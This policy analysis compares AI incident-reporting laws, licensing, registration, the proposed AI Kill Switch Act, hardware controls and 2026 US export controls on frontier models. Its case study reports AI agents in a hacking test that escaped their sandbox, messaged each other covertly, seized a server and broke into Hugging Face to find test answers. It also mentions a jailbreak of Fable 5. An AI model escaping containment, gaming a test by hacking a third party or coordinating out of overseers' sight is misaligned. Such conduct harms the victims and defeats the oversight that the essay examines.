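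New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office to oversee developers. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that closely mirrors the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions and enforcement as nearly identical. Illinois also requires outside audits starting in 2028, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*.

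The EU's AI Act covers more models because its compute threshold is lower. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it, so the notice can come before training ends. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for these reports of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

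| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations, though the Commission can add smaller models |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
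| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

A big company could face a much larger fine in Europe than in California. California counts a developer as large if its revenue is above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a large developer's revenue. A developer with revenue of $25 billion could be fined up to $750 million in Europe.

According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), the three state laws let American developers meet some duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards instead. Developers may eventually have fewer forms to fill in as a result.

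### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already sold, and the other was a more capable research model it never intended to release. The tests ran on a network that was supposed to be isolated, with some of the models' safeguards turned off.

The agents escaped from the network and inferred that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, might hold the answers to the test. They broke into its systems to look for them. Lecher (2026), in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, puts the number of agents involved at 700. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

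| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test. They decide it need not stop. |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken control of an internal software server, and shuts it down. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by another route. |
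| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | A new alert starts another investigation at OpenAI. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

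Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected the intruder, largely with its own AI, and recognised it as an autonomous system of AI agents. Hugging Face also told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had records of what its agents were doing, but it did not connect them with the break-in until a week after it ended.

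*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the hacking incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception trigger might have applied, and that also requires an increased catastrophic risk. New York's law was not yet in force, and it might not have covered the incident anyway because its definitions are so similar.

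SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have come closer. It would have given developers 72 hours to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

The European code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. The break-in fits that description, but the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. The research model, which did most of the hacking, had never been on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but OpenAI was testing a different form of it. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident in Europe. Even if it had to, the Commission could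 not yet have fined it for not reporting.

If all these rules had applied and their time limits had started on 20 July, the deadlines would have been 23 July for New York, 25 July for the European code and 4 August for California. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, before all three deadlines. Shorter deadlines would have made no difference, because the developer did not know there was anything to report until the damage was done.

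A rule requiring companies to report near misses could have helped. On 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its servers, although they had not yet broken into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been required to report this within 24 hours, a regulator would have known by 6 July, the day before the hacking tests resumed. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet, and a 15-day deadline on 20 July.

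An early report might not have prevented the break-in. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, but the agents found another that nobody knew existed. Still, a regulator could have asked whether the tests had to resume so soon. It might also have asked about the agents' use of the server as a message board. Staff had noticed this by 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not realise its significance. Before the Three Mile Island accident, too, people who understood the problem had failed to get a warning to those who could act on it.

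California's AI law, SB 53, did not require anyone to report the incident. Afterwards OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and soon subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about its security. On 16 November he sued the company, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit relies on California's general law against unfair business practices.

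### Would registration be enough?

Nearly all these reporting duties could exist without a licence. McKernon and colleagues want governments to keep a register of frontier models without requiring a licence or setting a safety standard. Before deploying a model, a developer would register its size, the computation and data used to train it, the results of any safety tests, and how the developer protects it. The developer would then confirm or update the entry twice a year.

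The register would be mostly confidential. A developer that failed to register could be fined a percentage of its annual turnover, and businesses would have to check that any frontier model they used was on the register. A hospital or bank would therefore help enforce the law by refusing to buy an unregistered model.

The main argument for requiring only reporting is that governments do not yet know what else to require. A register is cheap, requires little information that developers don't already have, and gives officials evidence for better rules later. It also gives officials less power to abuse, because if they can only receive information, they cannot hold up a company's product because the president dislikes it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, also treats compulsory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than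 detailed rules can.

This proposal would have missed the model that did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face case. Developers would join the register before deployment, but OpenAI never meant to deploy that model, and it had no customers to check. If a government required registration before training, it would know that such a model existed, but it would still have no power to stop the tests.

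A licence could require a developer to get the regulator's consent before resuming dangerous tests after a serious failure, much as Britain's nuclear regulator can make a company wait at important stages. It could also let inspectors demand records at any time, whereas Bonta needed a subpoena. A developer that hid an incident would risk losing its licence as well as being fined.

Registration can also turn into licensing. McKernon and colleagues cite the American register of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which records who has access to the pathogens and how each laboratory keeps them secure. Officials inspect the laboratories and check the backgrounds of key people, and a laboratory cannot begin this work until officials approve its registration. A government that wants to verify the information on a register, and act when it is false, needs many of the same staff and powers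 as a licensing authority.

### What developers leave out

A developer decides what to record and how to describe it. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) said that, besides the break-in at Hugging Face, it was finding a "small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed passwords or similar credentials to get into accounts on other services. By 30 September it had notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaving models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, since OpenAI was still investigating in July and some of the later notices were about less serious behaviour. But a regulator that relied on the first report alone would have badly underestimated the problem. Lecher reports that Bonta also complained that the company had not given details of dozens of other incidents.

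One remedy is to require further reports. The European code calls for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Another is to accept reports from other people. The FDA collects reports of harm from doctors and patients as well as drug companies, and SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents. On 16 July, Hugging Face could have told a regulator about an unidentified AI agent. The regulator could have asked every frontier developer to check its own tests, and OpenAI might have found the link a few days sooner.

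Developers also cannot report what their monitoring misses. OpenAI says that the safeguards on its commercial products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it was not using them in these tests. Developers have to turn off some of these safeguards for hacking tests, but they can still monitor a model without restraining it. OpenAI has since promised to monitor its internal models more closely. A licence could require such monitoring, and the regulator could test it by staging a harmless escape and timing how long the developer's staff took to notice.

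### Too many reports, and too few readers

A low reporting threshold would produce far more reports than California receives now. Agents run millions of tasks during training and testing, and many of them try things they should not. If developers reported every blocked attempt to reach the internet, a regulator the size of CAISI, with perhaps 30 experts, would spend all its time reading those reports.

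The FDA gets around two million reports of side effects a year and relies partly on software to find patterns in them. This works for drugs because one report of a rash looks much like another. Understanding an unusual AI incident takes someone who knows the test, the network and the model. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting laws like SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe how to sort incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also want California to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

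A regulator could do both by asking for urgent reports only when a model gets access or control that its developer meant to deny it. Failed attempts could go into the quarterly return as totals. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report the events of late May and 5 July urgently, but not the attempt on 8 May, when an agent tried to reach the internet and failed.

### Keeping secrets from everyone else

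Developers will write franker reports if their competitors cannot read them. SB 53 therefore exempts incident reports from California's public records law and requires state agencies to consider trade secrets and public safety before disclosing anything, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Security is also a good reason to delay publication. The agents at OpenAI exploited flaws in software that other companies use, and publishing details of those flaws before the software's maker had fixed them would have helped criminals.

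But secrecy also keeps other developers from learning. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an annual summary of incidents with the companies' names removed. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a summary detailed enough to be useful may reveal which one it describes. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states at least share confidential reports with one another, over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Developers need the information even more than officials do. An AI regulator could send them confidential warnings, as the American nuclear industry's own institute has done for power plants since Three Mile Island.

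### People on the inside

The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, similar to the NRC's resident inspectors. The main advantage is that evaluators could see raw information before the company interpreted it. A resident evaluator at OpenAI could have read the alert of 27 June, asked why agents in a hacking test were leaving each other messages, and told the regulator that the test was still running.

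Two evaluators at each of five frontier developers would cost about $3.5 million a year, at the $350,000 per expert that the Institute for Progress estimates for CAISI. That is cheap for an early warning, but two people could read only a tiny fraction of the records, because agents work through the night on thousands of tasks at once. The evaluators would therefore need the company's monitoring tools and the right to attend its incident meetings. They would also learn valuable secrets and might hope for a job at the company. Moving them after a few years, as the NRC does with its inspectors, would help, as would a temporary ban on working for the developer afterwards. Still, having inspectors on site did not prevent the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

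The company's employees know much more about it than any visitor. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a grave danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It also requires large developers to give them a way to report concerns anonymously. New York's law has no whistleblower protection, according to CSIS.

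California's SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to an outside evaluator, even one the company has hired. This gap became important this autumn. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them was the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations it had asked to review the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says the employees mishandled sensitive information and broke its rules, and it isn't clear from the public evidence who was right. If a licence relied on private auditors, it would be sensible to protect employees who gave them relevant information, provided the auditors had to keep it confidential.

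Audits can also discourage developers from leaving things out of their reports, because an auditor can compare the reports with the company's internal records. CSIS recounts that California added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the bill passed, and that New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois kept its audits, which start in 2028. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objects that nobody yet has the infrastructure to do audits credibly, though the start date gives auditors some time to develop it.

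An annual audit would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. It would help in the following year, when staff deciding whether to report an alert would know that an auditor might read the same log.

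## Could an AI licence be enforced and taken away?

A driver who loses a licence has to stop driving, and a radio station that loses one has to switch off its transmitter. The owner of a nuclear plant has to shut down the reactor but keep cooling and guarding the fuel, which stays hot and radioactive. Some people drive or broadcast illegally, but the authorities can seize the car or the transmitter when they find it.

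A frontier developer that lost its licence would still have the model's weights, probably with backups in several places, and customers may have built the model into their own products. The effect of withdrawing the licence depends on who has copies of the weights and who is running them.

### Three things to stop

A developer can suspend a model that customers reach over the internet by no longer answering their requests. Anthropic's models were suspended this way in 2026. But a hospital that relied on the model would immediately lose part of its own service, so a regulator might hesitate to order a suspension. The regulator could instead block one dangerous use, or give customers time to switch to an older model. The weights would still exist after a suspension, so the developer should have to keep protecting them from theft, much as a reactor's owner guards the fuel.

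A training run is easier to stop because no customers depend on it. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can pause and later resume without losing much work. The main cost is idle hardware, which at $2 an hour per chip comes to $4.8 million a day for 100,000 Nvidia H100s. But the saved copies make cheating easier, since a developer could resume training in another data centre. Inspectors would need to check how the developer was using its other chips.

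UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once a model's weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. A government could order websites to delete the weights and forbid companies to use them, but anyone who had already downloaded them could keep running the model in private.

Even lawful users would be hard to find. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use is hard to track. The report compares the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Removing that equipment took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars, even though it was visible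 and so easier to find than a model. For open-weight models, the regulator's important decision therefore comes before release, because withdrawing the licence later affects only what the developer does next.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's argument

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argued that governments could not enforce a licence for long and would do harm by trying. Their argument has four main steps:

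1. People with bad intentions can ignore the law and train a model without a licence, so the government has to find them.
2. It could make data centres report customers who use a lot of computing, but the cost of training a model with any given capability keeps falling, so smaller and smaller customers would matter.
3. Catching them all would eventually take "draconian" surveillance and unprecedented cooperation between countries.
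4. Meanwhile, licensing would leave a few companies in control of the best models, which would make several risks worse.

Their evidence for falling costs came partly from image recognition, where training a system to the same standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that training Falcon, then one of the best open language models, would cost less than $1 million, using 384 chips for two months. They accepted that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but thought it would "at most, buy a few years of time".

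Kapoor and Narayanan worry about control of advanced models being concentrated in a few companies. If thousands of apps depend on one model, a single security flaw exposes all of them. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, someone it rejects once may be rejected everywhere. The companies that control the models also gain influence over what people can say and come to believe, and over the politicians who write the rules. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather have a wide range of academics, companies and charities building and testing advanced models.

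A licence that anyone can evade could still reduce competition if honest start-ups obeyed the law and criminals did not. That would be the worst outcome, because the law would remove competitors without removing the danger.

### Training has become both dearer and cheaper

The first check is cost, which depends on whether the model has to be the best in the world. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI that the cost of the most expensive training run rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI had earlier projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued, too much for all but the best-funded organisations.

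Even these figures understate what it takes to lead, because a developer runs many experiments before it settles on how to train the final model. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training of models it released. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026. Very few organisations can spend this much, and it would be hard to do so in secret.

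Matching an existing model takes much less computation than training the first model to reach that level. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score and estimates the computation used to train each model. Its computation estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Released | Weights | Operations used in training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
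| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kapoor and Narayanan were right that the cost of a given capability would keep falling. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out five months after GPT-5 and scored nearly as well with less than a tenth of the computation. It scored far higher than GPT-4 with about a quarter of the computation. If renting chips for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, a run the size of Kimi K2.5's costs around $8 million. Experiments and salaries would add a lot to this, but many companies could afford it.

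It falls partly because followers learn from leaders. They read published research and sometimes use distillation, in which a company sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The company gets some of the benefit of the other developer's experiments without paying for them. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese developer MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude this way. The House Homeland Security Committee concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models.

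This gives a licensing authority some leverage, because a developer has to offer a model to customers before outsiders can distil it. A licence could require the developer to check who its large customers are and to look for accounts used to send questions in bulk. These checks would not stop distillation completely, since a determined company can spread its questions over thousands of accounts.

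### How far behind are the open models?

Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models vary with the test. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers cannot train their models on questions they have never seen.

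For hacking, UK AISI reported in July that open models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The gap may be widening again. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation.

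An average can hide a large difference on the most dangerous tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, significantly weaker at hacking than the latest frontier models. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that the testers gave models 41 tasks involving flaws in the engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The strongest models ran code of their own choosing in an average of 20 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none. Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's weights.

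Still, open models can already do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that programmers had published but users had not yet received.

### What are a few months worth?

Supporters of licensing can reply that a licence need only bind the few companies at the frontier, because new dangers appear in their models first. If a regulator finds that a model can break into well-defended networks, it can delay the model's release while software companies fix the flaws the model has found. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

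Licences are harder to enforce because models that match the frontier become widely available soon afterwards. If downloadable models stay six or seven months behind in hacking, anyone will be able to download one as good at it as GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027. Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. People who run a model at home don't need a data centre that a regulator could inspect.

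The "few years" that Kapoor and Narayanan thought licensing might gain now look more like several months, at least while foreign developers publish the weights of models that rival the best from a few months earlier. Whether that is long enough depends on the danger. Several months is enough to fix a browser and send the update to most users, but it may not be enough to replace a hospital's old computers, or to develop a vaccine and manufacture it for everyone.

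Licensing could shrink the American lead over Chinese developers. If a regulator delayed every American release by three months while Chinese developers carried on as before, a six-month lead would become a three-month one. The lead would shrink less if Chinese developers depend heavily on distilling American models, because the delay would slow them too. Nobody knows how much they depend on distillation, and this is one of the more important open questions about licensing.

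The evidence on concentration is also mixed. Even without a licence, very few developers build frontier models, mainly because it costs so much. Open-weight models are the main source of cheap competition, and they help defenders as well as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. It also quotes a critic who thinks this benefit is overstated, because criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A licence covering only the most capable models would leave most of this competition in place, but one covering every model able to help a hacker would remove much of it, at least within the law.

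### Finding an unlicensed training run

A compute threshold is useful to an enforcer because an inspector can estimate the size of a training run from its chips and electricity use before the model exists. The model's capability can't be estimated this way.

The weakness is that better methods keep reducing the computation needed. If a capability takes *C* operations today and methods become *g* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years it takes:

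*C* ÷ *g*^*t*

If efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 3 × 10^25 next year and less than 4 × 10^24 after three years. It would then be far below a threshold fixed at 10^26. On Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 was already below this threshold, and Kimi K2.5 was well below even the EU's threshold of 10^25.

A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but it would soon be licensing universities and small companies, most of them harmless. It could instead leave the threshold high and cover only the newest capabilities. The second choice is more workable, but the licence would then delay the spread of a dangerous capability without preventing it.

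Enforcement also depends on someone noticing the training run. Developers often rent chips from cloud companies, and the law could require these companies to verify their customers' identities and report very large jobs, much as banks report suspicious payments. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines for foreign customers. A cloud company could use the number of chips and the hours of use to estimate how much computation a customer could have done, without reading the customer's data.

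This would work well for the largest runs. If a developer split a run of 10^26 operations equally among ten cloud companies, each would still see about 10,000 H100s running for a month. A run the size of Kimi K2.5's would need only about 5,600 chips for a month, or 560 at each company, which might look like ordinary business. Splitting a run is technically awkward, though, because the chips have to exchange data very quickly. A rule for cloud customers would also miss any developer that owned its data centre, so the regulator would need to track chip sales as well.

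### Chips that need permission

Some researchers would build enforcement into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that works at full speed only while it has a valid digital key. The key permits a set amount of computing, which a meter on the chip measures, for instance by counting the ticks of its internal clock. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner gets another key.

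The design has to prevent several kinds of cheating. The authority signs each key with a secret code, and the chip can check the signature but cannot forge one. Each key names the chip it is for, so an owner cannot use one key on several chips. Each new key has a higher serial number, and the chip rejects any key numbered lower than the last one it used, so old keys stop working.

A regulator with this system could enforce the withdrawal of a licence by issuing no more keys. If each key lasted a week, the developer's last key would expire within a week, even in a country where the regulator had no inspectors.

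*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more flexible version, in which each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks what the chip is doing. This processor could require an unexpired key only for jobs above a compute threshold. The chip might also stop working unless its owner installed new software every three months or so, which would let the authorities change the rules as methods improved. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret codes and could destroy the chip.

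None of this is ready for use against a determined government. A state that owned the chips could take them apart and look for a way round the meter. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that manufacturers are producing more and more chips without these features, and that major design changes could take several years to reach production. The features would be easier to introduce because a few companies, most of them in the United States or allied countries, make nearly all the advanced chips. But Chinese manufacturers would have no reason to add American controls to their own chips.

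Whoever issues the keys could also misuse them. An official could punish a company without persuading a court, or even sending a letter like the ones the FCC sent to ABC. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of countries could share control, so that no government could change the rules alone. They expect such devices to govern only frontier AI, because smaller models can run on ordinary hardware.

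### Developers abroad

Most of the developers that an American licence would miss operate openly, outside American jurisdiction. MiniMax and Z.ai, for example, sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and publish most of their models. Well-known companies that follow another country's laws are more relevant today than the secret, law-breaking developer Kapoor and Narayanan describe.

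Congress could still regulate how foreign models are offered and used inside the United States. It could require any cloud company that offers one of these models to hold a licence, or forbid banks and power companies to use models no one has tested. Such rules would constrain businesses with reputations and assets to protect, but not a criminal who has downloaded a model. The government would also need to give open models more attention than it has so far. The Next Web reported in August that the White House's voluntary reviews covered certain closed models but apparently no open-source ones.

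A licence could drive users towards models beyond its reach. The House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States had no open-weight model able to compete with the Chinese ones on price and performance. If a licence made it harder for American companies to publish weights while Chinese models remained free to download, the main effect might be to give Chinese developers more customers.

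A national licence would still be useful as long as the most capable models are American. It would cover the companies most likely to discover a new danger, and the internal models that outsiders can't download. To control what happens afterwards, the United States would need China's cooperation or much tighter control of chips than it has now.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A regulator can suspend a model only if the developer can turn it off. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would legally require developers to have this ability. Companies would not need a licence to begin, but the bill would give the government much of the power it would need to enforce one.

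The Department of Homeland Security would require companies to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off some or all users, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider milder steps for less urgent risks, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version. These provisions are sensible because a regulator whose only option is a full shutdown, which could cut off users such as hospitals, will often not act.

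The department could order a shutdown after a serious incident. The bill lists four kinds:

- the model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down;
- it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage;
- it conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- it escapes control by pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

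A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and records, warn its users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify this, for instance by inspecting the site. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not reply within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

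Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day. Anthropic spends more than five times that on computing and infrastructure in an average day, so a rich company could afford to disobey for a while. The department could also ask the attorney general to take the company to court.

The bill covers only systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices, and only companies that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. As computing gets cheaper, a system can use more of it before reaching the $100 million threshold, even as dangerous capabilities require less. It is also unclear whether spending on experiments counts. On Denain and Wu's figures, including it could have raised OpenAI's 2024 total about tenfold.

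The measure Rep. Ted Lieu has argued for would do little about open-weight models, since it applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar. His main argument is that closed models are already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

Yet the bill might not have applied to the best-known of these hacks, the break-in at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. The break-in began in a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer might argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agents escaped, but it would be better to settle this in the bill than in court during an emergency.

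The department would also have to wait for an incident before it could issue an order, whereas a regulator that issued licences could act on a bad test result or a security failure before any harm was done. In late November the bill was still in committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their leadership, was pressing for a vote before the current Congress ends.

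## What happened when Washington controlled model releases without a licensing law?

In June 2026, the US government took two frontier models off the market, although Congress had passed no law for licensing or suspending such models. The Commerce Department used export controls, which govern what American companies may send abroad. Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of another model simply because officials asked it to.

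### The order of 2 June

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model far better at hacking than earlier ones. The Trump administration had promised to free AI companies from regulation, but its officials were soon considering mandatory FDA-style approval before release, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their models before public release, the Washington Examiner reported in *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

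The White House was ready to sign an executive order on frontier models in late May but abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency would use secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together.

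The order stated that nothing in this part authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order also gave nobody a right they could enforce against the government in court.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that would use it to defend against cyberattacks.

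At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company had to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. It had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the national security concern.

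The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

The administration considered this a serious danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

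Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak had produced only routine defensive work. It found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the code that exploited one of those flaws. If so, suspending Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, because they could use other models. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

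Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Lutnick told the company in a letter on 30 June that it no longer needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), but he reserved the right to bring the requirement back if Anthropic broke its commitments.

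### OpenAI waits for approval

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was unavailable. It showed officials what the model could do and, at their request, began with a limited preview for about 20 partners on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI sent customers' names to the government, which gave its views on them.

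OpenAI had already judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, fell below its "Critical" threshold for hacking. Sol found bugs in web browsers and some of the parts needed for an attack, but could not build a complete working attack by itself. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the preview as a short-term step and argues that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

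In July the Commerce Department approved a wider release of GPT-5.6, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

### A secret framework and a public accord

Officials finished the voluntary framework by their deadline at the start of August, but kept it private. The threshold for covered models was classified. Although the framework itself was unclassified, a White House official said they would not necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. A small developer could therefore be building a covered model without knowing it.

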